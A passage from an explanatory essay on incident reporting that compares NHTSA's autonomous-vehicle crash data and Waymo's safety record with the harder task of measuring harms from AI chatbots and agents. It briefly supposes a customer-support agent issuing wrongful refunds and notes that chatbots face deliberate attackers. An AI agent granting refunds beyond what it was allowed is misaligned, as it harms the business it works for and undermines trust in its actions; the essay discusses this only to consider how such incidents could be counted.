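Designers of such a register can learn from the flaws in the crash data. Companies had filed updates and duplicates, so Teoh and colleagues had to reduce 1,692 records to 977 separate incidents. They think reading every description will be unsustainable as fleets grow, and AI agents could produce far more reports than cars do. NHTSA also raised its reporting threshold in June 2025, so a later fall in reports would not necessarily mean fewer crashes.

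The customer-support agent could have a record almost as informative as Waymo's. Its maker could count refund requests, compare the agent with human staff who handle similar requests, and find many of the wrongful refunds in payment records. The shop could check those records itself, as Austin's bus cameras provided a check on Waymo.

General chatbots have no unit of exposure comparable to the mile. Some miles are more dangerous than others, but Waymo can adjust for where and when they are driven. One conversation may be about a recipe and the next about suicide, and an agent's run may last seconds or days. Chatbots also lack a human baseline, because no group of people does the same mixture of work. Researchers could compare a chatbot's medical advice with doctors' advice, but that would cover only a small part of its use.

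Harm from a chatbot is also often harder to see. A serious crash leaves damaged cars and usually a police report, but a person who follows bad medical advice may fall ill weeks later and never connect the illness to the advice. The developer may then record no violation.

Cars also face few deliberate attackers, while chatbots and agents face many, so a clean record from ordinary use is weaker evidence for them.
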